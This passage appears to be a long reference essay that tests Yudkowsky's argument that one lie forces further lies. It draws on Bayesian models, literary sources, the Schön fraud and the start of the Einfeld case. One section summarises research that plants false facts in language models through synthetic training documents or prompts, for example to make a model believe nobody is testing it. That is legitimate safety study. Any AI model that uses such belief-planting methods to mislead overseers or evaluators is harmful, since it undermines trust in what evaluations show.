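# Does one lie require more lies? The entanglement argument for honesty

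## What the argument claims and where it comes from

The entanglement argument for honesty is that causes connect facts to one another, so a false statement conflicts with many true ones, and a liar who wants to stay believed may have to lie about those too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, set it out in October 2008 in a short blog post, *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*. The post is one of a series in which he defended a rule against lying that allows almost no exceptions.

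Its main illustration is an invented conversation. One person asks another where he was, and he falsely answers that he was on a business trip. When asked what the trip was about, he says he can't discuss it because it was a confidential negotiation with a major client. That should end the questions, but the questioner is pleased that the firm now trusts him with such things and proposes to call his boss to thank him. So the liar has to add that the boss is out of the office.

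Nobody in this conversation is suspicious. The liar gets into trouble because the others mean well, which the liar had not planned for. Each follow-up lie is also easier to check than the lie it covers, since anyone can call an office but few people could find out what happened on a trip. The liar has still not been caught when the conversation breaks off.

### Terms

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes false, made so that the listener will believe it. The philosopher Sissela Bok uses nearly the same definition, and *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life* (infed.org) traces similar definitions as far back as Augustine. The definition excludes silence and true statements chosen to mislead. It includes statements that the speaker believes false but that happen to be true. The entanglement argument gives no reason against telling such a lie, because no fact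 conflicts with it.

Two facts, A and B, are entangled when learning one changes how likely the other is, so that P(B given A) differs from P(B). This sense of the word is unrelated to quantum physics. Yudkowsky had used it the year before in *What is Evidence?* to explain why anyone should trust a belief. A mind worth trusting ends up believing that snow is white if and only if snow is white. A machine that beeps at winning and losing lottery numbers alike is useless to a gambler because the beep carries no information about the draw.

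A trace is an observable fact that would probably be different if the lie were true. If the man in the dialogue had really been negotiating with a client, his boss would know about it, so the boss's puzzlement on the telephone would be a trace, as would the lack of a hotel bill.

A supporting lie is a lie told to keep an earlier one believed. The major client and the absent boss are both supporting lies. The man could have simply refused to answer the question about the trip, which would not have been a lie, though it might have made the questioner more curious.

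### Four claims

Yudkowsky runs several claims together in a few paragraphs. It helps to pull them apart, because each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. The trace claim: a lie conflicts with more facts than the liar can foresee.
2. The spread claim: protecting a lie tends to require supporting lies.
3. The exposure claim: other people find lies out more often, or at greater cost to the liar, than liars expect.
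4. The rule claim: because of the trace, spread and exposure claims, one should follow a near-absolute rule against lying.

Each of these claims can be true while the next one is false. Suppose a man tells a colleague that he spent Sunday gardening when he spent it in bed. His lie contradicts many facts, including the length of his grass and whatever the neighbours saw. The trace claim is true of this lie, but the spread claim is not, because nobody ever asks him more about it. One of the earliest replies to *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* made much the same point, that most people do not care enough to sort out the lies they hear and are bad at it when they try.

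A lie can also need many supporting lies without ever being exposed. The man with the business trip may go on to invent a client's name, a second trip and a reason for missing the office party. Each invention takes effort, adds to his worry and could go wrong, but he may still die without being found out.

A lie can also be exposed without leading to more lies. Yudkowsky mentions rapists convicted, and false accusers discredited, years later by evidence they had not known they could leave. These cases don't depend on supporting lies, since one laboratory test can expose a lie that stood alone for decades. The exposure claim could therefore be true in two ways, because traces can expose a lie directly or supporting lies can give it away. Evidence against the spread claim would rule out only the second.

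The biggest leap in the argument is from exposure to the rule. One commenter under the post agrees that lies require new lies and can grow out of control, and calls this a fundamental reason to avoid them. But the commenter also describes a grandmother who hid Jews during the Nazi occupation and told a Gestapo officer that nobody was in the house. She was risking her life, and the commenter thinks she was plainly right to lie. A person can accept the argument's first three claims and still believe that some lies are worth the danger.

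### The modest version and the popular one

The 2008 post claims less than its title suggests. "Not all lies spin out of control," Yudkowsky writes, since "we don't live in so righteous a universe", though the spiral in the dialogue "does occasionally happen". He grants twice more that some lies are never discovered and some liars never face consequences. He argues that lies are less safe than liars believe, because liars underestimate how closely facts are connected in what he calls, half in jest, the Great Web of Causality.

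That is a claim about miscalibration, and it can be true even when the risk is small. Suppose a liar thinks the chance of exposure is one in a thousand when it is really one in a hundred. He has underestimated the risk by a factor of ten, but he will still get away with the lie ninety-nine times out of a hundred. Whether the mistake should change his decision depends on how much exposure would harm him, which the entanglement of facts does not determine.

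Yudkowsky also stops short of the rule claim here. He says he doesn't know if he would go so far as to call honesty the best policy, because "it's sometimes okay to shut up". He concludes that being honest or staying silent exposes a person to less of the kind of risk that multiplies out of sight than telling outright lies does. Readers seem to have taken the post in this limited sense. When LessWrong, the community blog built around Yudkowsky's ideas, reran the post in 2012, the one-line summary was only the trace claim, that a perfect lie is very difficult to tell.

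One commenter objected to the comparison because the truth can also spin out of control, for instance when a boss goes out of his way to make an honest employee look like a liar to his spouse. When someone powerful has prepared a false story well, everyone who contradicts it sounds dishonest. The commenter wanted somebody to sort situations into types and count how often truths and lies go wrong in each. This seems the right request, but the post has no such count, only the dialogue and a handful of examples.

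Popular versions of the argument leave out the qualifications. The Marginalian (2012) quotes the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris as saying that "lies beget other lies" and that the liar must keep protecting them from collisions with reality. Harris applies his warnings even to white lies, which people tell to spare someone's feelings. Yet the same article mentions one study that found lies in 38 percent of encounters among college students, and another that classed 10 percent of communication between spouses as deceptive. These second-hand figures are rough, but if every lie needed more lies to protect it, and those needed still more, the students would have been lying almost constantly. Most lies at that rate must be small ones that nobody follows up.

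Yudkowsky did not always keep to the modest version. His follow-up post, *Dark Side Epistemology*, opens with a much stronger claim, without the qualifier "occasionally": "If you once tell a lie, the truth is ever after your enemy." It sums up the earlier post as the idea that "the truth being entangled, lies are contagious". The modest version is the one worth testing, because a single lie that required no more lies is enough to refute the popular one.

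### Older forms of the idea

The saying that a liar should have a good memory was already a proverb in the first century, when Quintilian offered it as practical advice to advocates in *Institutio Oratoria*, a Roman manual of rhetoric. An orator who presents a false account in court must make it fit the persons, dates and places involved, and should tie it to something everyone admits is true. Above all, he must not contradict himself, which Quintilian says inventors of stories often do, because details that each help the case may not agree with one another. Quintilian then advises inventing only what cannot be checked against evidence: one's own private thoughts, the words of the dead, the words of someone with the same interests, or those of an opponent whose denial nobody will believe. He understood the trace claim well, at least as it applies to a courtroom, and used it to teach advocates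 how to lie better.

The line most English speakers know, "Oh, what a tangled web we weave, / When first we practise to deceive!", comes from Walter Scott's 1808 narrative poem *Marmion*. People usually quote it as a moralist's warning, but in the poem the deceiver says it. Lord Marmion, whom another character has just denounced for forging a letter, realises that De Wilton, the knight he thought he had disposed of, is alive and has told his story. Marmion thinks the charge will fail, but he will have to dodge the "sharp questions" of the lady Clare and keep two women, Constance and a nun, apart. He is complaining about the work his deception requires, most of which is managing witnesses. Constance is already dead, though he learns this only when he is dying. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post replied with another couplet, saying roughly that people get quite good at deceiving with a bit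 of practice.

Bok comes closest to the spread claim. In *Lying* (1978) she argues that a first lie tends to need others to patch it, so the liar always has more mending to do, and she counts this among the drawbacks that liars leave out when they weigh up a lie. In Bill Moyers's television interview *Sissela Bok*, recorded after the Iran-Contra affair, in which American officials concealed secret arms sales to Iran, she agrees that examples of public deceit are "very contagious" because people copy the lies they see others tell. This could happen even if no lie ever needed a supporting lie, whereas the contagion in Yudkowsky's title spreads from fact to fact within one liar's story. Bok also makes something like the exposure claim, at least about governments. She tells Moyers that state secrets surface in the long run, though often after they have done terrible harm. Like Yudkowsky in the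 modest version, she leaves room for exceptions, and she says that whether there should never be any lies is the wrong question.

### What the 2008 version adds

Quintilian's liar fails because he forgets what he said, a problem that a perfect memory or a notebook would solve. Yudkowsky's liar can remember every word and still fail, because his story conflicts with facts he never knew about. In Yudkowsky's example, someone lying to a geologist about a pebble does not know what a geologist can learn from a stone, and so cannot know which details to falsify.

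Framing the argument in terms of causes and evidence explains why liars should be expected to overestimate their safety, because they judge it only by the conflicts they can think of. On this account, the danger also depends on what the listener knows and on knowledge that does not exist yet. A better memory or a more convincing manner does not protect a liar against either. Yudkowsky notes that a lie about who fathered a child may have been safe until genetic testing became common.

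If the danger of lying comes from entanglement, a lie should be fairly safe when it has few noticeable connections to anything else, or when nobody is in a position to read the traces. A commenter suggested that lies about one's own past motives are the flawless kind, particularly when the motive was vague in the first place. Quintilian had put private thoughts first on his list for the same reason. Unlike the older proverbs, the causal version gives a way to tell such lies apart from the dangerous ones, which makes it easier to test.

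### The posts around it

*Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* appeared on 15 October 2008, directly after a post on ethics called "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)". "Protected From Myself" and "Ethical Inhibitions" followed within four days. Yudkowsky argues for the rule claim in this wider series, using what he calls ethical injunctions, which are rules to refrain from a kind of act even when one has concluded that it is right. In the later book edition, *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* comes just before "Of Lies and Black Swan Blowups", whose title refers to rare and very damaging surprises.

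In the comments, a reader accused Yudkowsky of overreaching for a practical reason not to lie, and said he should admit either that honesty is an end in itself or that lies are useful. The reply, which a later commenter credits to him, was that honesty is an end in itself, but that people underrate its benefits because these involve "unknown unknowns and black-swan bets". A black-swan bet is a choice that usually brings a small gain but occasionally causes a large loss that the chooser's model left out. On this view, the entanglement argument is an extra reason for a conclusion he already held on other grounds. Refuting it would not change his commitment to honesty, but it would matter a good deal to someone who has no such commitment and is deciding whether to tell a particular lie.

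Yudkowsky had in mind lies told for a good cause. He worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit concerned with the safety of future AI systems, and people had suggested to him that such an important cause might justify some lying. The wiki article *LessWrong* lists the institute under its later name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

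## How a false statement conflicts with other facts

The trace claim is that a lie conflicts with more facts than the liar can foresee. Testing it requires a way to judge how strongly a fact counts against a lie, because many of the facts that conflict with a lie in principle are much too weak as evidence for anyone to use.

### What makes a fact a trace

*What is Evidence?* begins with an untied shoelace. Sunlight bounces off the lace into its owner's eye, the eye sends signals to the brain, and the owner believes that the lace is untied. If the lace had been tied, a different pattern of light would have reached the eye and produced a different belief. Light from the lace leaves no detectable mark on a rock, so nobody can learn about the shoelace by examining the rock, though photographic film would have recorded the light.

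Lying doesn't change these chains of cause and effect. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, a man falsely claims he was on a business trip. His situation can be drawn as a diagram in which every fact is a point and every arrow means "causes". The point in the middle is where he really spent the day. Arrows lead from it to the hotel bill he does or doesn't have, his boss's memory and his phone's location records, and other arrows lead into it from whatever made him go there. His words to the questioner are a point at the edge, caused by his wish to hide something. His lie changes only that point, and the rest still depend on where he was.

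A trace doesn't have to be an effect of the event that the liar is hiding. One commenter under *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* imagined shuffling two cards and sending them, unseen, in spaceships to opposite ends of the galaxy. A passenger who turns over one card learns at once what the other is, though neither card affects the other. Similarly, a firm that was negotiating with a major client would probably have a draft contract. The trip would not have caused the draft, but the lack of a draft is still evidence that the trip didn't happen.

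How much it counts depends on a comparison. Call the liar's statement S and the observation E. The likelihood ratio is

P(E given that S is false) / P(E given that S is true)

or, in words, how many times likelier the observation would be if the statement were false than if it were true. By Bayes' theorem, a listener should multiply the odds against S by this ratio. A ratio of 1 changes nothing, as with the lottery machine that beeps at every number.

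In an invented example, the questioner starts out 95 percent sure that the business trip happened, which is odds of 19 to 1. She looks for a hotel bill and finds none. If genuine travellers lose the bill one time in ten, and a man who stayed at home never has one, the likelihood ratio is 10 and the odds fall to 19 to 10. The missing bill conflicts with the lie but does not expose it on its own, because she is still about 66 percent sure that he went. Then she calls the boss, who has never heard of the trip. If that would happen after one genuine trip in fifty, the ratio is 50, the odds become 19 to 500, and her confidence drops below 4 percent.

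Yudkowsky's technical definition of evidence uses a related quantity, Shannon mutual information:

I(S; E) = Σ P(s, e) × log₂ [ P(s, e) / (P(s) × P(e)) ]

The sum runs over the four combinations of S being true or false and E happening or not. It gives the number of bits by which looking for E reduces uncertainty about S, averaged over the possible findings. (A fair coin toss carries one bit of uncertainty.) The questioner begins with about 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the trip, and looking for the bill removes about 0.15 of them on average. But the liar already knows that there is no bill, so he should consider the likelihood ratio of an empty drawer instead of this average.

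Some facts settle a question only when combined. A commenter under *What is Evidence?* gave an example in which someone looks at two cards from a shuffled deck and promises to build a monument on the Moon if their colours match. The chance that they match is 25 in 51, and it stays the same if you see that the right-hand card is red, but if you see both cards you know the answer. Similarly, a parking receipt from one city and a café receipt from another can each look innocent until somebody notices that they show the same hour. This supports the trace claim, because a liar who checks his story against twenty facts one at a time has not checked it against the 190 pairs they form.

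Yudkowsky more or less rejects the stronger claim that every fact bears on every other. He points out that a penny on Earth exerts a gravitational pull on the Moon, but thermal noise and quantum uncertainty swamp the effect, and no astronomer could work out from looking at the Moon which way up the penny landed. His Great Web of Causality includes only noticeable connections, which are far fewer than the physical ones. The trace claim therefore has to be about noticeable facts, and what is noticeable depends on who is looking.

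### The pebble and the geologist

Yudkowsky's main example of an expert observer is a geologist. In *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*, he imagines handing one a pebble and falsely saying that it came from a beach at Half Moon Bay, California. The geologist immediately calls him confused or a liar. Perhaps the pebble is the wrong kind of rock, or isn't worn enough to have come from a beach. Yudkowsky doesn't know enough about pebbles to say, and his point is that a liar may not know enough to foresee how an expert would detect the lie.

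The liar's risk of being caught depends on the geologist's likelihood ratio, but he judges it by his own. To him, a small grey pebble could equally well have come from anywhere, so the ratio is about 1 and the lie seems free of risk. The geologist knows which rocks occur along that piece of coast and may see a mineral that hardly ever turns up there, so his ratio might be in the hundreds.

So far this is a good argument, but nobody in it has shown a real pebble to a geologist. The follow-up post, *Dark Side Epistemology*, came closer by accident. In it, Yudkowsky changed the example to a driveway pebble that the liar claims to have found on a beach. He suspected that a geologist could tell the difference, since a stone worn smooth by water shouldn't look like a drop of solidified lava.

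A geologist replied in the comments that most geologists, the commenter included, couldn't tell the difference. The pebbles in driveways and concrete mostly come from rivers and beaches, so a stone that looks like a beach pebble would be expected in a driveway, and the lie would have worked. The commenter offered the correction as an example of how an expert can use a pedantic point to distract people from a sound argument, not as a refutation of the post, and added that a pebble from a mountaintop would have served Yudkowsky just as well.

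Yudkowsky put the correction in a footnote that ends with "Case in point". He seems to mean that he hadn't known where driveway pebbles come from, and that this is exactly the kind of link a liar fails to foresee. He is right at least that he had overlooked a chain of cause and effect, from beach to gravel supplier to driveway.

But the link Yudkowsky had missed made the lie safer. He expected the stone to conflict with the story, and it didn't, because water really had shaped the stone and its later journey by truck left no mark the geologist could use. If the geologist had written in to say that driveway gravel is easy to spot, Yudkowsky would surely have counted that in his favour too. If he would have counted either reply as support for the claim, then neither is evidence for it by the standard of *What is Evidence?*

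The episode supports only a weaker claim, that people who don't know a field are bad at predicting what an expert in it can detect. They may miss real conflicts or imagine false ones, and the trace claim holds only if liars miss more real conflicts than they imagine false ones. There is some reason to expect this, since liars judge their safety by the conflicts they can think of. But people who worry about being caught may imagine dangers that don't exist. The pebble example can't show which error is more common.

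The correction also affects the original example less than it may appear to. A random driveway pebble could well have come from one of the world's many beaches, but it has a much better chance of looking wrong as a pebble from Half Moon Bay, which is one stretch of coast with its own rocks. A more specific lie generally has more traces, which is why adding a major client to the business trip made the liar's position worse.

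Several commenters thought Yudkowsky had also exaggerated in a larger way. He had written that one could read the laws of physics from a single pebble, but not the countries and people of this Earth, because other planets would produce an identical stone. One commenter objected that electromagnetism holds a pebble together and gravity is negligible at that scale, so an indistinguishable pebble could exist in a universe with a quite different law of gravity. Even Newton's second law could be wrong, as one theory of galaxies proposes, without changing the pebble. Someone answered that without gravity there would have been no stars and so no pebbles. The commenter replied that a different law of gravity was not the same as none, and concluded that it is also easy to overestimate how entangled facts are.

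Another reader asked whether some exotic set of physical laws might produce the same structure, and whether someone with godlike powers could lie by changing the laws until completely different circumstances produced exactly the same pebble. A later commenter defended the pebble example, arguing that the gravity of everything around the pebble moves its atoms very slightly and that a close enough measurement would detect this. The commenter conceded, however, that the measurement would show only the direction and strength of the pull, not what was pulling.

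These objections all rely on the fact that different histories can produce the same pebble. When they do, the pebble has a likelihood ratio of 1 between those histories, so even an expert can't use it to tell them apart. A liar who happens to choose a false history that would have left the same pebble as the true one is safe from that particular trace, which is why the lie about the driveway pebble was safe. The trace claim still holds for many lies, but the number of traces varies greatly from one lie to another, and a liar can misjudge it in either direction.

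### How many traces, and who checks them

The danger to a liar also depends on whether anyone looks. Nobody in the 2008 discussion put numbers on this, so the model that follows is this reference's own, and the inputs are invented for illustration. Suppose that a lie has n traces. For each one there is a chance q, the check rate, that it reaches someone who can see that it conflicts with the lie. If the traces are independent and any one of them is enough to expose the lie, then

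chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each of a lie's n traces independently has probability q of exposing it, the lie goes undetected with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 2 percent, the chance of exposure is about 10 percent with 5 traces, 33 percent with 20, and 87 percent with 100. It first exceeds 50 percent at 35 traces.

Suppose a liar's story has 20 traces, of which he has thought of five. If he judges by those five, he will put the risk of exposure at 10 percent, when it is 33. If he deals with all five, by forging a hotel bill and so on, he may believe that the risk is now zero, but the other 15 traces still leave a 26 percent chance of exposure.

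This result assumes, however, that every trace has the same check rate, which usually won't be true. Suppose the five traces he thought of have a check rate of 10 percent each, because they are the obvious things to ask about, and the other fifteen have a check rate of 0.2 percent each. His risk is about 43 percent before he prepares and 3 percent afterwards. He still doesn't know about the other fifteen traces, but that hardly matters because almost nobody will check them. Liars do seem likely to foresee the obvious questions first, so a large number of unforeseen traces is not enough to make a lie dangerous.

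Correlation between traces makes an even bigger difference. One conflict usually goes unnoticed because nobody is curious, and then the others go unnoticed too. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that no one ever looks into the story and a 10 percent chance that an investigator does, with a 20 percent chance of finding each trace. Each trace still has a 2 percent chance of being found overall, but the chances of exposure are very different.

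| Number of traces | Independent traces | Traces found only if someone investigates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 7% |
| 20 | 33% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |

The chance of exposure can't go above 10 percent, however many traces there are, because that is the chance that anyone investigates. Extra traces make an investigation more likely to succeed, but no more likely to happen. The trace claim is therefore most worrying for someone who expects scrutiny anyway, such as a politician, a defendant or a scientist with a surprising result.

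The model treats any conflict that someone notices as fatal to the lie, which makes lies look riskier than they are. The missing hotel bill, for example, still left the questioner two-thirds sure that the trip had happened. But the model also holds the check rate fixed, which makes lies look safer. In practice, one suspicious fact leads people to look for more, and technology can make old traces readable. One commenter under *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* warned that the tools of twenty years later would be able to piece together the digital trails people were leaving. Yudkowsky imagines an extreme case in which a superintelligence scans the whole Earth and learns of every lie that has left evidence in anyone's brain. Such a scan would expose many lies by raising the check rate, even though the lies would leave no more traces than before.

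### Schön's graphs

Jan Hendrik Schön was a physicist at Bell Labs, the research arm of Lucent Technologies. Around 2001 he published a paper every eight days on average, many of them in *Science* and *Nature*. He reported transistors made from single molecules and superconductivity in organic materials, which would have changed electronics if the results had been true. Other laboratories tried to reproduce his results and failed.

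Those failures were weak evidence that Schön's results were false. The experiments were supposed to be extremely delicate, so a competent group might well have failed even if the results were genuine. Physicists who couldn't repeat his work could blame their own samples.

Schön was caught because of the noise in his data. Measurements of a current jitter randomly around the underlying curve, so even if two experiments produce curves of the same shape, their noise should differ. In 2002 Lydia Sohn, then at Princeton, noticed that two of Schön's experiments, carried out at very different temperatures, had identical noise. Schön told the editors of *Nature* that he had submitted the wrong graph by accident. Paul McEuen of Cornell then found the same noise in a paper about a third experiment.

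As a rough model, suppose the jitter at each of 20 points goes up or down at random. An independent experiment would match all 20 about one time in a million, while a copied graph would match every time. The likelihood ratio is therefore about a million, so it hardly matters how much one trusted Schön beforehand. But Schön could admit that the data were copied and still deny any dishonesty, because a mix-up of files would produce the same match. The third graph was damaging because the same accident was much less likely to have happened again.

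Bell Labs appointed a committee chaired by Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University. In its September 2002 report, the committee found scientific misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations it examined. Schön had used the same data, sometimes whole graphs and sometimes pieces of curves, to represent different materials and devices. He had plotted some curves from mathematical functions and presented them as measurements. When the committee asked for his original data, it learned that he had kept no proper laboratory notebooks and had deleted the files. He said he had deleted them for lack of disk space. The committee cleared his co-authors of misconduct, and Bell Labs dismissed him.

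The committee sorted the allegations into three groups: substituted data, unrealistic precision and results that contradicted known physics. Each group shows a different way a false statement can conflict with other facts. The physically impossible results conflicted with general laws, as Yudkowsky's examples tend to do. The unrealistic precision conflicted with what is known about measurement, because real data scatter more than Schön's did. The substituted data conflicted only with each other. Like the two cards, one of his graphs was unremarkable alone and incriminating beside its duplicate. The number of possible conflicts of this kind grows quickly as a liar produces more graphs, since 10 graphs make 45 pairs and 100 graphs make 4,950.

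This case supports the trace claim about as strongly as any single case could. Schön was an expert deceiving other experts in his own field. He knew that real data are noisy, yet he overlooked a conflict that anyone could see with the two graphs side by side. The case also shows how low a check rate can be. The matching graphs had passed co-authors, referees and editors, and had been in print for months, available to readers with strong professional reasons to look closely. A famous exposure can't show how many similar frauds have gone undetected.

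### False facts planted in language models

AI safety researchers have run something like a controlled test of the trace claim, though for a different purpose. They wanted to know whether they could make a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, believe a falsehood. This could help test how a model behaves, for instance by making it believe that nobody is testing it. A large model has learned far more facts than any human listener, so if false statements conflict with many other facts, it should be well placed to detect the conflicts.

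In these experiments, the researchers correspond to the liar and the models to the person who hears the lie. The results are therefore evidence about whether a false belief can persist among true ones, not about whether a speaker can keep a story consistent while knowing it is false.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false facts, one at a time, mostly in a model called Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the facts by how hard they expected each to be to plant:

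- events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025;
- earlier events that conflict with the training data but not with basic knowledge, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022;
- subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air;
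- egregious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, when it really weakens with the square of distance.

The researchers ran into the trace problem before training anything. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for example, a year might not be the same length. To handle such consequences, they wrote several paragraphs for each false fact describing a world in which it was true, with background and supporting reasons. Another model then turned each description into 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers trained Llama further on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

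The researchers tested the result in several ways. They asked a model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F to write code for a smart oven, advise on safety in commercial bakeries and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. They also told models that someone had just trained them on something false and asked them to answer from common sense. They had a second model argue against the planted fact over four turns of conversation. Finally, they used simple classifiers called probes to look for differences between true and false statements in a model's internal activity.

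Models applied most of the planted facts to problems several steps removed, kept to them when told to be suspicious, and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. They gave up the egregious facts much more easily. The model with the false law of gravity held two incompatible beliefs until a question made it compare them. It used the law to solve physics problems, but when Slocum and colleagues showed it a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong, it could identify the law as the error.

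The probes gave similar results. The researchers put 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller model and searched for any single direction in its internal activity that separated truth from falsehood. They could identify most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. How likely the original model had found a false statement before the extra training predicted well how firmly it took hold, accounting for roughly 60 percent of the variation between facts on most measures (r² near 0.6).

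We would expect this if some lies conflict noticeably with far more facts than others do. An inverse cube law of gravity conflicts with the orbits of the planets, the tides and physics textbooks, while a false report of a golfer's decision conflicts with some news reports and very little else. When a false event is plausible, even a model with extensive knowledge may have no information that contradicts it strongly enough to matter.

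Part of the explanation, though, is that the models weren't checking for contradictions. When the researchers had a reasoning model think longer and look for them, it switched between the true and false claims during its reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases. On egregious facts it typically switched from false to true, but on plausible ones it tended to switch from true to false. One model's reasoning on the cake question included the common advice of 350°F, but the model still answered 450°F. A conflict between two beliefs doesn't determine which one the model will drop. The researchers suggest that current training may not reward models for questioning what they firmly believe, in which case better critics could find conflicts that these models missed. In the terms used above, the experiments may have measured a low check rate rather than a small number of traces.

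Producing these beliefs also took a lot of text, typically between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and egregious facts benefited from more. When the researchers trained a model on paraphrases of a single description instead of varied documents, it did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. Documents that contradicted the invented background weakened the belief, but whether the documents named respectable institutions made little difference. This process resembles a sustained propaganda campaign more than an ordinary lie about where someone was on Tuesday. An ordinary liar has far less supporting material, though his listeners also know far less.

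Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to plant false facts using fewer resources. They trained one small model on documents about thousands of false facts, placing the relevant fact before each document, so that the model would learn to accept any fact in that position. They then gave it new false facts and measured how often it acted on them without mentioning where they came from. On simple questions, the rate rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. They use "believe" to mean only that the model behaves as if it believes the fact.

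These beliefs were weaker under pressure than those from training on a single fact, and egregious facts were again a weak point. Events after the end of the training data were also a weak point this time, although they had been among the easiest facts for Slocum and colleagues to plant. The model had no prior information about such events and tended to attribute the fact to the text it had just received. This suggests that a falsehood can attract attention even when it conflicts with nothing, if the listener remembers who supplied it.

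Sutradhar and Roger also found that planting a single false fact by the older method damaged an ability with no obvious connection to that fact. They asked models whether various names were real or fictional, using 24 real names and invented ones such as "orrenite" and "the Ondari River". Models trained on one false fact lost much of their ability to tell the two apart, although they did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. This may be because the training used thousands of documents that described invented people and institutions as if they were real. Such documents would teach a model to treat unfamiliar names as real whether or not the central fact was false, so the result may not show one false belief leading to others.

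The best evidence for the trace claim in this research is a trace the researchers left by accident. Slocum and colleagues found that when they asked a model whether it held any surprising or unconventional beliefs, it often named the planted fact. The documents used to plant the fact contained words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web text does, and the model had apparently learned the association. The researchers had revised the documents to remove obvious signs that a machine had written them, such as an unfilled "[Name Here]", but had not thought to check for words expressing surprise.

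## When one lie requires another

Most traces never force a liar to say anything more. The man in Yudkowsky's dialogue has no hotel bill, but he doesn't have to talk about that unless someone asks for one. The spread claim, that protecting a lie tends to require supporting lies, therefore depends on what other people ask as well as on the facts.

### When a trace forces a supporting lie

A trace forces a supporting lie only when three things are true at once:

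- somebody notices the trace or asks about it;
- an honest answer would expose the first lie;
- silence or a vague answer would cost the liar too much.

Suppose a woman phones in sick, spends the day at the beach and comes back to work with a sunburnt nose. If nobody mentions it, she needs no second lie. If a colleague asks which doctor she saw, she can truthfully say she didn't see one, which is plausible because people with a cold often don't. If someone asks what was wrong with her, she can say she would rather not go into it, and most people will drop the subject. But if her manager asks for a medical certificate, she has none to give, and she could lose her job if she refuses to discuss it. She then has to forge one, claim to have lost it, or confess.

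She could still confess. "Force" here means only that every alternative to another lie would expose the first one or have consequences she is unwilling to accept.

By this test, of the two supporting lies in *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*, only the one about the absent boss was forced, because silence would have let the questioner make her call. The man volunteered the lie about the major client, and that impressive detail made her want to call, so part of the spiral came from his saying more than he needed to.

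### A branching model

How far lies spread depends on how many further lies each one requires. The following model is this reference's own, and its inputs are invented. Suppose each lie forces R further lies on average. The first lie leads to R others, those lead to R², and so on, so if R is below 1 the expected total, counting the first lie, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

If each lie requires an average of R more, one lie leads to an average total of 2 lies when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9, counting the first. When R is above 1, the total has no limit and the chain can keep growing. Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic for infections.

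R depends on how often a trace forces a lie. Suppose a lie has 20 traces, people ask about 10 percent of them, an honest answer would expose the lie half the time, and in half of those cases staying silent would be too damaging. Then R = 20 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If people ask about 18 percent of the traces instead, R rises to 0.9 and the expected total goes from 2 lies to 10. When R is close to 1, even a small increase in questioning raises the expected total sharply.

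The averages don't show how much individual chains vary. The table models the number of further lies with a Poisson distribution, the standard choice for counts of independent events.

| R | Expected total of lies | Chance that the first lie needs no others | Chance that the chain ends by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 82% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 100% |
| 1.5 | no limit | 22% | 42% |

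At R = 0.9, more than half of all chains stop at one or two lies, and a minority of very long ones brings the average up to 10. About one in six people who told three such lies would need at most one supporting lie for each, and might well conclude that lying is easy. Even at R = 1.5, 42 percent of chains end. Yudkowsky's remark that not all lies spin out of control is therefore compatible with an R above or below 1, and a liar's own experience is a poor guide to which it is.

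More questioners raise R, because each may ask something the others didn't. Time also raises R, at least for some lies. People soon stop asking about a single evening, but a man who falsely says he has a medical degree will face new questions whenever he changes jobs or a neighbour falls ill. Having several audiences raises R as well. Someone who told his wife he was travelling and his boss he was ill has to stop them from comparing what he told them, and may need a new excuse for every office party. Scott's Marmion had this problem with Constance and the nun.

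The model treats all lies as alike, but R can fall or rise along the chain. It can fall when a supporting lie shuts off a whole line of questions, as "it's confidential" often does, and rise when a supporting lie is easier to check than the lie it protects. The model also doesn't account for how dangerous each lie is, so ten trivial excuses count as worse than one perjury. A large number of supporting lies doesn't always mean that the liar is in trouble, since planners of wartime deceptions prepare them in advance. Real chains end when the liar confesses, gets caught or runs out of people to convince.

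Nobody seems to have measured R for everyday lies. What people usually offer instead is a story in which it was high.

### The judge and the speeding ticket

Yudkowsky's example is Marcus Einfeld, a retired judge of the Federal Court of Australia and the founding president of the country's human rights commission. In two sentences, *Of Lies and Black Swan Blowups* (a 2009 post reprinted on the website Read the Sequences) lists Einfeld's honours, reports that he went to jail over lies that began with a speeding ticket, and draws a moral. The wording follows Clive James's BBC radio essay *The Speeding Judge* (2009), so the steps in the story are worth checking against news and court reports.

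In January 2006 a speed camera in Mosman, a suburb of Sydney, caught Einfeld's silver Lexus doing 60 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. The fine was only A$77, or about £36. According to The Canberra Times' *Former judge Einfeld gets at least two years jail*, the sentencing judge, Bruce James, found that Einfeld had lied to avoid demerit points on his licence. He already had enough points to be at risk of losing it.

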